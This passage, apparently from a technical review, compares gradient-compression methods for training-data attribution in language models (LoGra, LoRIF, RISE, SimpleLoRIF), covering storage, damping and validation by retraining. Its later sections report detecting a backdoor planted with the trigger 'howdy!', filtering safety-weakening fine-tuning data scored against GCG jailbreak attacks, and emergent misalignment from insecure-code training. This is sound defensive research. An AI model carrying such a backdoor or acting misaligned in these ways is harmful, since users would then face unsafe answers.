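Even if K-FAC is exact, the selection only approximates the top of the spectrum. Suppose A has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and B has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. Keeping the top two directions on each side keeps the products 1,000, 500, 10 and 5 but drops 100 · 1 = 100. Two-sided projection must keep every combination of the chosen input and output directions, so it can't replace a weak combination with a stronger one outside that set.

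Weight sharing adds another error. The principal-component version beat random projection on two image benchmarks but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect the cause is their K-FAC code, which was written for layers without shared weights and may have picked the wrong directions for a transformer. They therefore chose random projections for their large language models.

### LoRIF's truncated curvature

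LoRIF keeps the projection random and approximates the curvature matrix afterwards. Let **G** be the matrix with one row per training example and one column for each of the k projected numbers, so that the undamped curvature matrix is **G**ᵀ**G**. A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions v_1, v_2, … in the k-dimensional space, with singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … . The squared singular value σ_i² is the total squared length of all training gradients along v_i, which makes it an eigenvalue of **G**ᵀ**G**. LoRIF keeps the top r directions and treats the curvature in all the others as zero:

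**G**ᵀ**G** + λI ≈ V_r Σ_r² V_rᵀ + λI,

where V_r has the r directions as its columns and Σ_r has their singular values on its diagonal.

The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, gives the inverse without ever building a k × k matrix. Li and colleagues' score then simplifies to

influence ≈ (1/λ) · [ g_te · g_tr − Σ_{i ≤ r} σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ) · (v_i · g_te)(v_i · g_tr) ].

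The score starts from the plain dot product and subtracts most of the match along the directions that dominate the training gradients. This gives each of the r kept directions its exact weight, 1/(σ_i² + λ), and every other direction the weight 1/λ. For example, with squared singular values of 100 and 1, λ = 10 and r = 1, the weights are 1/110 and 1/10, while the exact second weight is 1/11.

LoRIF stores only V_r and the r singular values, about k·r numbers. For k = 65,536 and r = 256, they take 67 MB instead of 17 GB. For the MLP layers of GPT2-small at f = 4, they take 2.4 GB with r = 4,096 and 9.7 GB with r = 16,384.

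Li and colleagues compute the decomposition with a randomized algorithm that rebuilds the rows of **G** in batches from the stored low-rank factors, so **G** never has to fit in memory. The curvature term is therefore computed from the rank-c approximations, not the original projected gradients. The decomposition can still be slow. On GPT2-small, it took 30 minutes at f = 4 with rank-1 storage and r = 4,096, and 5 hours with rank 32 and r = 16,384. On OLMo-3-7B at f = 16, it took 2 hours, compared with 70 hours for computing the gradients.

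At query time, LoRIF computes the first dot product directly from the factors. For the sum, it rebuilds each training gradient and multiplies it by V_rᵀ, which takes k·r multiplications per example and layer, regardless of the number of queries. The alternative is to apply the inverse to each query and then compare vectors of length k, which takes about k multiplications per training example and layer for each query. LoRIF's order therefore takes fewer multiplications once the batch has about r queries or more.

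### Why the small directions matter little

The term for direction i in the sum is (v_i · g_te)(v_i · g_tr) times a weight of σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ), up to the common factor 1/λ. Li and colleagues give two reasons why this term is small when σ_i² is far below λ. The weight is close to σ_i²/λ, and the training gradients have small components along v_i, with a mean square of σ_i²/n. For example, a direction with σ_i² = λ/100 has a weight about 50 times smaller than one with σ_i² = λ. Its typical training component is 10 times smaller, so its term is about 500 times smaller for the same query component.

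The argument only covers directions with squared singular values well below λ. If the first dropped direction has σ² = 10λ, its weight is 11 times too large, and r is too small. Li and colleagues measured how much of the total squared length of **G** the top directions hold, using 100,000 examples per model:

| MLP layers | Top 10% of directions | Top 25% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, f = 32 | 42% | 60% | 79% |
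| OLMo-3-7B, f = 128 | 36% | 52% | 72% |
| Apertus-70B, f = 256 | 53% | 66% | 81% |

The top directions hold more than their share, but a substantial part of the curvature lies outside them. LDS is a better test, because it measures the effect on the scores. On GPT2-small it rises steeply when the first curvature directions come in and then levels off well before r reaches k:

| Stored gradients | Directions kept | LDS |
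|---|---|---|
| Whole matrices, f = 8 | none (dot product) | 0.058 |
| Whole matrices, f = 8 | all | 0.312 |
| Whole matrices, f = 16 | 2,048 | 0.208 |
| Whole matrices, f = 16 | all | 0.214 |
| Rank 1, f = 16 | 2,048 | 0.139 |
| Rank 1, f = 16 | all | 0.141 |
| Whole matrices, f = 4 | 4,096 | 0.353 |
| Whole matrices, f = 4 | 16,384 | 0.388 |

At f = 16, r = 2,048 covers 22% of the directions in an MLP layer, and the loss from truncation is within the error of about ±0.01. At f = 4, r = 4,096 covers only 3%, and the score was still rising as r increased. There is no untruncated score at f = 4 because LoRIF ran out of memory without truncation. Li and colleagues also found that the score levels off at a smaller r with low-rank storage, presumably because errors in the stored gradients limit it by then.

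The larger models are harder to judge. LoRIF's best OLMo-3-7B run kept 256 of the 176,128 directions in an MLP layer, about 0.15%, which is far below the shares measured above. Its tail-patch score was good, but nobody has run the same projection with more directions kept, so we don't know what the other directions would add.

### Choosing the damping constant

The papers set λ in different ways:

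| Method | Rule for λ |
|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of each layer's curvature matrix |
| LoRIF, published results | 0.1 times the mean of the top r eigenvalues |
| LoRIF, released code | 0.5 times the mean of all eigenvalues |
| GraSS and FactGraSS | grid search over ten values from 10⁻⁷ to 100 |

Choe and colleagues took their rule from Grosse and colleagues and also used it for EK-FAC. Under this rule, a direction with an average eigenvalue keeps 91% of its contribution, and one with an eigenvalue a hundredth of the average keeps 9%.

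LoRIF's published rule gives a larger λ because it averages only the top eigenvalues. If the top 10% of directions hold 36% of the total, their mean is 3.6 times the overall mean, and λ is larger by the same factor. A larger λ makes truncation safer, since more of the dropped directions lie well below it. But under this rule, raising r from 4,096 to 16,384 at f = 4 lowers λ as well as keeping more directions, so the gain of 0.035 in LDS may come partly from the lower λ.

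Li and colleagues changed the rule in their released code because the new one was more stable across values of r, so running the code with the new rule will probably not reproduce the published scores exactly. The code also offers a tail correction, which gives the dropped directions a shared average curvature instead of zero.

Hu and colleagues use a grid search to choose the value with the best LDS, which requires dozens of retrained models. A user with a 7-billion-weight model has no LDS to tune against and must use a fixed rule, so that user may get worse results than the GraSS figures.

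Differences in damping also make it hard to compare LoGra's scores between papers. Its best GPT2-small score in the GraSS experiments, 0.234, used tuned damping, while the 0.214 that Li and colleagues report at f = 16 used the fixed rule. The projected dimensions, training sets and retraining set-ups also differ, so we can't tell from these two scores how much tuning helps. Running LoGra, FactGraSS and LoRIF on the same trained models, with the same search over λ for each, would separate the effect of compression from that of damping.

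## Do the rankings agree with dense projection, full gradients and retraining?

Comparing two-sided projection with a dense projection of the same size measures the error added by projecting each side separately. Comparing it with a full-gradient method measures the error from projecting at all. Comparing it with retraining also tests the approximations that influence functions make before any projection, so a method can reproduce the full-gradient ranking exactly and still predict the results of retraining poorly.

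### Dense projection at the same size

Choe and colleagues used LDS and the brittleness test to compare LoGra with TRAK, EK-FAC, GradDot and RepSim on three models small enough to retrain up to 1,800 times: a simple network that classifies pictures of clothing, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText. Every method was limited to a single final checkpoint. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above the others. The comparison with TRAK covers only the image classifiers, because TRAK had no public implementation for language models.

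LoGra's lead over TRAK doesn't show that two-sided projection is as good as dense projection, because the two methods differ in more than the projection. LoGra used a larger k, and Choe and colleagues credit part of its lead to the larger k. TRAK also takes gradients of a log-odds score instead of the loss, and it was designed to average over several trained models, but the single-checkpoint rule excludes such averaging. The mixed results of LoGra's principal-component version show that the choice of directions matters too. A clean test would fix the score, the curvature term, the damping and k, and change only the projection matrix.

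Hu and colleagues compared a dense Gaussian projection with other projections at equal k, on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. All the projections in this test act on the whole gradient, within TRAK. The table gives LDS and compression time.

| Projection | k = 2,048 | k = 4,096 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian | 0.410 (3.1 s) | 0.425 (5.5 s) | 0.435 (10.8 s) |
| Fast transform (FJLT) | 0.415 (0.9 s) | 0.436 (1.4 s) | 0.435 (2.4 s) |
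| Sparse transform (SJLT) | 0.417 (0.5 s) | 0.428 (0.5 s) | 0.436 (0.5 s) |
| Random mask | 0.380 (0.2 s) | 0.405 (0.1 s) | 0.432 (0.2 s) |

The dense matrix has no advantage over the two fast transforms, and the random mask nearly matches them at the largest k. The comparison does not include LoGra, but it suggests that a fast transform of the whole gradient could replace a dense matrix where the dense one is too big.

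On GPT2-small, every variant Hu and colleagues tried projects or masks the two sides separately. FactGraSS is the closest to an unstructured projection, but it first masks each side, so its near-tie with LoGra doesn't isolate the effect of the two-sided structure. Choe, Hu, Li and their colleagues all report LoGra scores on GPT-2 models, but none compares them with a dense projection with the same k.

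Comparisons with dense projection are missing for large models because the matrices need too much memory. One dense projection matrix for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer takes 275 GB at k = 4,096. Even for ResNet-9 and a music transformer, the Gaussian matrices were too large for Hu and colleagues' GPU memory.

An H200 has enough memory to run the test on GPT2-small. At f = 32, the dense matrix for an MLP layer has 5.4 billion entries and takes 22 GB, so the GPU could process one layer at a time. The fast transform would not need a stored matrix. Li and colleagues have already trained the 500 models that LDS requires. The experiment would show how much the extra variance of two-sided projection affects the ranking.

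### Full gradients on GPT2-small

Li and colleagues measured LDS at four projection factors. They stored the projected matrices in full, so rank-c storage does not affect these scores. The k column gives the projected dimension of an MLP layer, and the times are for 487 queries.

| Method | k | LDS | Store | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 32 | 2,304 | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |
| f = 16 | 9,216 | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56 s |
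| f = 8 | 36,864 | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211 s |
| f = 4, truncated curvature | 147,456 | 0.388 | 2,297.7 GiB | 1,548 s |
| EK-FAC | full gradient | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

Each halving of f adds between 0.075 and 0.098 to LDS and quadruples the storage. At f = 4, LDS is within error of EK-FAC's (both have confidence intervals of about ±0.012), and the search takes 26 minutes instead of 20 hours. That run kept a ninth of the curvature directions in an MLP layer, and LDS was still rising with the number kept, so keeping all of them might raise it slightly above 0.388.

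This is the best evidence that two-sided projection can keep nearly all of a full-gradient method's accuracy, but it comes from a projection that stores one number for every 16 weights. At that ratio, the projected gradients for Llama3-8B's linear layers would take nearly 1 GB per training sequence at half precision, compared with the 1.6 MB that LoGra stored. Li and colleagues did not run EK-FAC on their 7-billion and 70-billion-weight models, so their results don't show how much accuracy the much smaller projections used there lose compared with full gradients.

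A better curvature approximation could also score higher than EK-FAC. Li and colleagues mention ASTRA, a 2025 method that uses EK-FAC's curvature as the starting point for an iterative solver, which estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient more accurately. LoGra doesn't make EK-FAC's Kronecker assumption, so it might score higher than EK-FAC at f = 2, though the store for this 124-million-weight model would then grow to about 9 TiB.

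Two methods with equal LDS can still rank the training examples differently. If two sets of predictions each have a correlation of 0.39 with the retrained outputs for a query, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere between −0.70 and 1. One method might predict well for the subsets where the other fails. Measuring agreement requires comparing the scores directly, as Heo and colleagues did with EK-FAC.

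Different formulas applied to the same stored gradients can also give very different scores. At f = 8, Li and colleagues found an LDS of 0.058 for GradDot, 0.262 for TrackStar and 0.312 for LoGra, with query times between 210 and 241 seconds. On this model, leaving out the curvature term reduces accuracy more than cutting the projected dimension by a factor of 16.

TrackStar also trails LoGra at f = 16, by 0.180 to 0.214, and the two are level at f = 32. In Chang and colleagues' fact-retrieval experiment, by contrast, full TrackStar beat the version they identify with LoGra. One likely cause of the difference is that TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, which helps retrieval by suppressing outliers but discards information about gradient size that improves LDS.

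RepSim has an LDS of 0.010 with an interval of ±0.009, so it is almost useless for predicting the results of retraining, even if its top examples look relevant.

The curvature term matters less in the tail-patch test on OLMo-3-7B than in LDS on GPT2-small, where it gave a fivefold gain. With f = 128 for both methods on OLMo-3-7B, LoGra scored 0.546% and GradDot 0.411%, a difference of a third. The tail-patch test probably favors GradDot because it takes only a single gradient step. The small projection may also contribute, because it gives LoGra a cruder curvature matrix.

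### Removing examples and retraining

Li and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test, which removes one example at a time and is closer than LDS to what the influence score is meant to estimate. They chose 50 of 1,024 WikiText sequences at random, before computing any scores, and trained GPT2-small with and without each one. Removing one sequence changes the model so little that randomness in training could hide the effect, so they repeated the test with 50 random seeds. Each seed needed one model trained on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models each missing one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs.

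Within a seed, all 51 models start from the same weights and train on the same batches in the same order, except that removing a sequence shrinks its batch from eight examples to seven. The measured effect of a removal is the average rise in a query's loss over the 50 seeds. Li and colleagues also averaged the influence scores over the 50 full-data models, then computed the rank correlation between scores and effects for each of 487 queries.

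The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (f = 4, rank 32) and 0.365 for LoGra (f = 8). The 95% confidence intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377, don't overlap. However, they come from resampling only the queries, so they don't reflect how a different draw of 50 training sequences could shift both figures.

Damping, as well as the larger projection, could explain LoRIF's lead, because the two methods' damping rules differ sharply on such a small training set. LoGra averages all 36,864 eigenvalues of an MLP layer's curvature matrix, at least 35,840 of which are zero here, while LoRIF averages only the largest 266. LoRIF's λ is therefore at least 36 times as large relative to the total squared length of the gradients. Running LoGra with the larger λ would show how much of the 0.032 gain comes from damping.

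This is also an easy test for projection, because with 1,024 training sequences k is far above the rank of each layer's curvature matrix. The result supports using influence scores from projected gradients to estimate the real effects of removing training data. It is much weaker evidence that the same projections would be accurate on a store of millions of examples.

The group-removal test uses the full set of 232,585 sequences. For each of 10 queries, Li and colleagues removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, retrained GPT2-small with three seeds, and measured the change in perplexity on the query. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher perplexity means worse predictions. The removed set depends on the query, the method, whether the highest or lowest scores are removed, and how many examples are removed, so the ten queries take 480 training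 runs.

| Examples removed | Highest-scoring, LoRIF | Highest-scoring, LoGra | Lowest-scoring, LoRIF | Lowest-scoring, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both methods rank the examples sensibly. Removing the top 128 sequences, about 0.06% of the data, does nearly a third as much damage as removing the top 1%. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter improves the prediction of the query even though the model trains on less text.

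The differences between the methods are small. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in four of the eight comparisons, and LoRIF does better in all four. These are the highest-scoring 25% and the lowest-scoring 1%, 10% and 25%. At 128 examples, the size closest to what a user would inspect when looking only at the top of a ranking, the test doesn't detect a difference between the methods.

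There is also no control that removes the same number of random examples. Every model trained for three epochs, so a smaller data set also meant fewer optimizer steps, which may explain part of the 13-point rise. This does not affect the comparison between LoRIF and LoGra, because the same number of examples was removed for each. Neither removal test includes EK-FAC or a dense projection. The tests compare two projected methods with each other and with retraining, so only the LDS results measure how much projection reduces attribution quality.

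### Keeping fewer layers instead of projecting them all

Leaving out most of the layers can also shrink a store. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared this with random projection on a fine-tuned language model with 1.2 billion weights. They split its gradient into 113 components, one for each weight matrix, including the token embeddings. Their greedy selection method starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves accuracy. Their projection method projects each component separately with an unstructured random matrix.

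Hinterleitner and colleagues judged the methods by retrieval. A language model paraphrased each of 988 fine-tuning examples, and an attribution method had to use the cosine similarity of gradients to pick out the original from five similar candidates found by keyword search. They regard passing this test as necessary, since a method that cannot recognize the source of a paraphrase is unlikely to rank influence correctly. In a harder version, they paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write its own answer.

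| Gradient used | Paraphrased example | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| MLP gate matrices, average of single layers | 0.992 | 0.256 |
| Attention value matrices, average of single layers | 0.980 | 0.198 |
| Best greedy selection | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

Guessing gives 0.20, so the full gradient fails almost completely in the harder version, while a small selection of components does clearly better. Random projection matched the full gradient very closely. Using 1% as many numbers as there are weights, it produced similarities in the paraphrased setting that had a similarity of more than 0.999 with the full-gradient ones. It also had the same poor retrieval as the full gradient, as a faithful projection should.

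The experiment therefore directly tests unstructured projection against full gradients, and projection passes. However, 1% of 1.2 billion weights is 12 million numbers per example, about 30 times as many as LoGra stored for each Llama3-8B sequence. The scores also have no curvature term, which is the part that theory predicts projection will distort.

It is less clear whether selection beats projection for attribution. The greedy search maximizes the same accuracy that Hinterleitner and colleagues report, so the gain from 0.22 to 0.36 may partly reflect fitting to those 988 queries. The harder version also assumes that the original example is the most influential one for an answer the model wrote itself. That isn't guaranteed, since the model was trained on far more text than the five candidates. Without retraining, a low accuracy could mean either that the gradient is a poor guide or that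 this assumption is wrong.

Selection also took less compute in the reported comparison, at about 4 GPU-hours, whereas random projection to 1% took 158, or an estimated 53 with cached gradients. This advantage doesn't apply to LoGra, because the comparison used an unstructured projection of the full gradient. A two-sided projection to LoGra's size adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes. LoGra's language-model runs already combined selection and projection by projecting only the MLP layers.

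### Using only the output layer

Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, go further and keep a single layer. Their method, RISE, uses the output layer, the matrix W that turns the final hidden state h_t of each token into a score for every word-piece in the vocabulary. Its gradient is again a sum of outer products,

G = Σ_t r_t h_tᵀ,

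where r_t holds the model's predicted probabilities at token t, with 1 subtracted from the entry of the token that really came next. Both vectors are available after the forward pass, so RISE needs no backward pass at all.

The vector r_t has one entry for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, but most are close to zero. Ran and colleagues found that the entries for the 128 most probable tokens plus the correct one hold 99.6% of its squared length. RISE, a two-sided projection of one layer, keeps roughly these entries, shrinks r_t and h_t separately with a sparse random transform of the same type as SJLT, and sums the outer products over positions t.

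Two texts with the same meaning but different words have little overlap in r_t, so RISE adds a second set of features that uses Wᵀr_t instead. This is the gradient that the output layer would pass back to the layer below, and tokens with similar rows in W contribute similarly to it. For the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", the r_t features ranked an advertisement for cat food and blankets above a paraphrase about a feline on a coverlet, while the Wᵀr_t features ranked the paraphrase higher. The final score is a weighted sum of the scores from both sets.

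RISE departs from a true gradient by scaling each shortened vector to length 1 before forming the outer product. In a true gradient, a token that the model predicts well has a small r_t and adds little to the sum, but in RISE it counts as much as a token that the model got badly wrong.

Ran and colleagues justify using one layer by measuring gradient energy, the squared length of each layer's gradient. On a 32-billion-weight model, the output layer had up to 27.8 times the energy of an average transformer layer. But large models have dozens of layers, and they report that the output layer typically holds only about 30% of the total energy. Energy is also a doubtful guide to influence, because the curvature term shrinks the directions in which training gradients are large.

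RISE has no curvature term. Ran and colleagues report that curvature corrections were unstable in deep pretrained transformers. They discount *Better Hessians Matter*, which found that better curvature approximations improve attribution, because it covers only small fully connected networks. That objection applies less to Li and colleagues' GPT2-small results, which show a large gain from the curvature term in a transformer.

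Earlier studies also differ on which layers to keep. According to Hinterleitner and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues found in 2022 that the last layers are a poor choice for language models because contributions cancel there, and recommended the word embeddings instead. In Hinterleitner and colleagues' own harder retrieval test, the first and last layers both did better than the middle ones.

The main tests of RISE ask whether it can find examples of a known type. In the backdoor task, a model learns from 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 438 of which contain the trigger "howdy!", and the method has to rank those first. In the other two tasks, it separates financial from medical text and well-written text from junk. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the right examples come first. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B, where RapidIn is a method that randomly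 projects full gradients:

| Method | Backdoor | Finance or medicine | Quality or junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 |
| TrackStar | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 |
| RapidIn | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 |

RISE has the best average, but TrackStar is slightly ahead on topics and RapidIn on quality. The same pattern holds for the 2.8-billion and 1-billion-weight models. RISE's largest lead is on the trigger-word task, which suits it best because a trigger word in the output shows up directly in r_t. On a 32-billion-weight model, one version of RISE stored about 8 KB per example and answered a query in 80 milliseconds, while TrackStar stored about 220 KB and took 3.7 seconds.

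A larger pool makes the task much harder. When Ran and colleagues added a million web documents to the 5,000 examples, only 5.9% of RISE's top-ten results contained the trigger. That is twice the share for keyword search and over a hundred times the share expected by chance. They used a small version of RISE with a model that had not trained on the backdoor data, so the larger pool may not account for the whole drop.

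The three tasks check which category the top examples belong to. RepSim, which like RISE compares final hidden states, shows why that check can't replace a retraining test. RISE adds the model's prediction errors to the hidden states, which may make a large difference. An LDS run on GPT2-small would measure that difference with no backward pass and a few gigabytes of storage.

Ran and colleagues train a model on the examples that RISE selects. They used a 32-billion-weight model to score a pool of 50,000 texts, 90% of them junk, and continued Pythia-1B's pretraining on the 5,000 highest-scoring texts. RISE's selection was 87.6% good text, against 65.1% for TrackStar, and perplexity on held-out good text after training was 2.33 against 6.63. These results show that RISE filters well and that cleaner data helps a model predict similar data. On a benchmark of science questions, Pythia-1B scored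 26.9% before the extra training, 26.6% after training on RISE's selection, and 28.3%, the best score, after training on a random selection.

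## How should dimension and rank be chosen for a given storage budget?

Suppose a user wants to index 1 million training examples for a model with 224 linear layers, the number in OLMo-3-7B and Llama3-8B, which have seven in each of 32 blocks. Each stored number takes 16 bits, and every layer is 4,096 by 4,096 to keep the arithmetic simple.

LoGra's full 64 × 64 matrices take 4,096 numbers per layer, or 1.8 MB per example and about 1.8 TB for the whole store. Rank-1 factors of 256 × 256 matrices take 256 + 256 = 512 numbers per layer, or 229 KB per example and about 230 GB for the whole store.

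### What f, c and N change

For N examples, L layers and two bytes per number, the sizes in bytes are

whole matrices = 2·N·L·d_in·d_out / f²

rank-c factors = 2·N·L·c·(d_in + d_out) / f.

| f | Numbers per side | Whole matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1.8 TB | 57 GB | 229 GB | 918 GB |
| 32 | 128 | 7.3 TB | 115 GB | 459 GB | 1.8 TB |
| 16 | 256 | 29 TB | 229 GB | 918 GB | 3.7 TB |
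| 8 | 512 | 117 TB | 459 GB | 1.8 TB | 7.3 TB |
| 4 | 1,024 | 470 TB | 918 GB | 3.7 TB | 14.7 TB |

Halving f or doubling the rank c doubles the size of a factored store. Storage also grows in proportion to the number of examples, so 10 million examples at f = 16 and rank 1 take 2.3 TB.

Real layers are often wider than 4,096. The MLP layers of OLMo-3-7B are 11,008 by 4,096, which increases rank-1 storage at f = 16 to about 310 GB per million examples. For 2.2 million examples, the formula gives about 640 GiB, and Li and colleagues report 647 GiB.

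At a cloud price of $0.03 an hour per terabyte, storing 1.8 TB costs about $40 a month and storing 230 GB costs about $5, so the saving is small and the shorter read time matters more. At about 2.2 GB per second, the speed of LoGra's OLMo-3-7B run, reading 1.8 TB takes 14 minutes and reading 230 GB takes less than two.

### The curvature data also takes space

The table below shows several ways to use 1.8 TB of storage. Its last column gives the size of the curvature data at 16 bits, with r = 256 directions per layer for the factored stores and a full k × k matrix per layer for LoGra.

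| Store of about 1.8 TB | f | k per layer | Curvature data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrices | 64 | 4,096 | 7.5 GB |
| Rank 8 | 16 | 65,536 | 7.5 GB |
| Rank 2 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 120 GB |
| Rank 1 | 2 | 4,194,304 | 481 GB |

Storing the curvature directions takes k·r numbers per layer, which grows fourfold each time f halves. At f = 2 they would far exceed the 141 GiB of memory on an H200 and would have to be loaded onto the GPU in pieces.

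Li and colleagues leave curvature data out of their storage figures because it doesn't grow with the number of examples. That is reasonable for millions of examples but misleading for a small training set. In their GPT2-small run of LoRIF with f = 4, c = 1 and r = 4,096, the curvature directions contain about 21.7 billion numbers, or 43 GB at 16 bits, while the gradient factors take 16.6 GiB. LoGra at f = 16 has about the same LDS and needs 143.7 GiB for gradients but only about 5 GB for curvature. Counting both gradients and curvature reduces LoRIF's storage advantage over LoGra from almost nine times to about 2.6 times.

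### The rule for f, c and r

Li and colleagues choose the three settings in this order:

1. Take the smallest feasible f, which gives the largest projected dimension.
2. Keep c as small as possible. Raise it only if the quality is still too low and f can't go any lower.
3. Make r as large as memory allows, until the quality stops improving.

For the 230 GB budget, f = 64 with rank 4, f = 32 with rank 2 and f = 16 with rank 1 all take the same space, and the rule gives f = 16 with rank 1.

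Li and colleagues call this an empirical heuristic and warn that the best settings can vary with the model, the data and the metric. The evidence for step 2 comes only from GPT2-small, where they tried ranks from 1 to 32. On OLMo-3-7B they tried four values of f between 16 and 128, all with c = 1 and r = 256. On Apertus-70B they tried f = 256 and f = 64, both with c = 1 and r = 512. They didn't test a higher rank on either large model, so nobody knows at which f a second column would start to help on those models.

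Steps 1 and 3 also share the same memory, so each halving of f leaves room for only a quarter as many curvature directions. The rule gives priority to f, which is probably right for rank-1 storage because LDS levels off at a smaller r than it does with whole matrices. Before indexing everything, a user could build small stores from a sample of the data with two or three settings and compare their tail-patch scores.

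### What it costs to build the index

The first build stage computes, compresses and writes the gradients, and the second prepares the curvature term. Li and colleagues used one H200 for OLMo-3-7B (2.2 million examples) and two for Apertus-70B (3.8 million).

| Model and method | f | Gradients | Curvature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | 67.5 h | 13.5 min | 68 h |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 67.5 h | 2 min | 68 h |
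| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 70 h | 2 h | 72 h |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | 180 h | 18 min | 180 h |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 185 h | 30 min | 186 h |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 195 h | 5 h | 200 h |

The two methods take almost the same time because both run every token forward and backward through the whole model. Two-sided projection adds about 1% to that computation at f = 128 and several percent at f = 16. At OLMo-3-7B's rate, the million examples in the worked budget would take about 31 GPU-hours whichever store the user chooses.

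The choice of c noticeably affects running time on a small model, where the forward and backward passes are quick. On GPT2-small at f = 4, the first stage took 17.5 minutes with rank 1, 41 with rank 4 and 59 with rank 32. Most of the increase comes from the extra power iterations.

A user who controls the training run can avoid most of the separate gradient pass. EleutherAI's open-source attribution library, *Bergson*, can save gradients while the model trains, which slows training by about 17%. The weights are still changing when these gradients are saved, so scores computed from them measure something different from scores computed at the final checkpoint.

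### When the extra building time pays off

LoRIF often takes longer to build than LoGra and less time to query. If P is a method's building time and L its time per batch of queries, the two methods have used equal time after

K* = (P_LoRIF − P_LoGra) / (L_LoGra − L_LoRIF)

batches. Li and colleagues computed this for four pairs of settings in which LoRIF's quality was similar or better:

| Model | f, LoGra | f, LoRIF | Extra building time | Time saved per batch | Break-even |
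|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 32 | 16 | 2 min | 13 s | 9 batches |
| OLMo-3-7B | 128 | 16 | 4 h | 312 s | 46 batches |
| Apertus-70B | 512 | 256 | 6 h | 865 s | 25 batches |
| Apertus-70B | 512 | 64 | 20 h | 244 s | 295 batches |

A batch is 487 queries for GPT2-small and 1,000 for the other two models, so 46 batches on OLMo-3-7B are 46,000 queries. Few people have that many questions about one model. But both methods must read their whole store even for one query, so someone who asks one question at a time would probably break even after about 46 questions.

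In some settings, LoRIF never makes up for its longer building time. For example, LoRIF with f = 4 and c = 32 on GPT2-small is slower than LoGra at f = 8 both to build and to query. A user would choose it for its higher LDS. At f = 128 on OLMo-3-7B, the two take equally long to build, and LoRIF is faster to query from the first batch.

If all the queries are known in advance, a store may not be needed. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the EleutherAI library, notes that a program can stream the training data once, score each example against the queries and keep only the scores. This needs little disk space and no lossy compression, but new queries require another pass. The paper recommends a reusable store when there are many queries.

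### A stripped-down version for filtering data

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleLoRIF, a method for finding fine-tuning examples that look harmless but weaken a chat model's safety training. SimpleLoRIF projects each layer's gradient to 32 × 32 and keeps rank-1 factors, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. It drops LoRIF's curvature term, scores examples by gradient similarity alone, and uses only the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass can stop early and needs less compute.

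Stopping early saves the most time, and Reddy and colleagues report a 92% speed-up from it on a set of maths problems. Using two blocks instead of four lowered the detection score from 0.684 to 0.65, and using six or eight gained little. The projected dimension had little effect on speed, as expected if the model's own passes take most of the time. With a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model, they processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. If the method covers all seven linear layers in each of the four blocks, the store takes about 3.4 GB at 16 bits per number.

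They then scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses from another data set, removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned several models on the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to each request, averaged over three training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
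|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The filter beat random removal on all four models, and scores on general, coding, maths and medical benchmarks mostly held steady. This comparison uses retraining and a proper control, but it tests only whether the top fifth of the ranking is worth removing. Removing more didn't help. With 40% removed, the rate for Llama 3.2 1B rose to 39.0%, slightly above the unfiltered figure.

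Reddy and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They checked whether the gradients of 6,000 insecure-code examples resembled those of the harmful answers more closely than the gradients of 6,000 similar but secure examples did. An insecure example outranked a secure one with probability 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is random guessing. Before the insecure-code fine-tuning, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552. The signal did not always carry over between models, and the figure fell to 0.247 when the Qwen model processed harmful answers written by the Mistral model.

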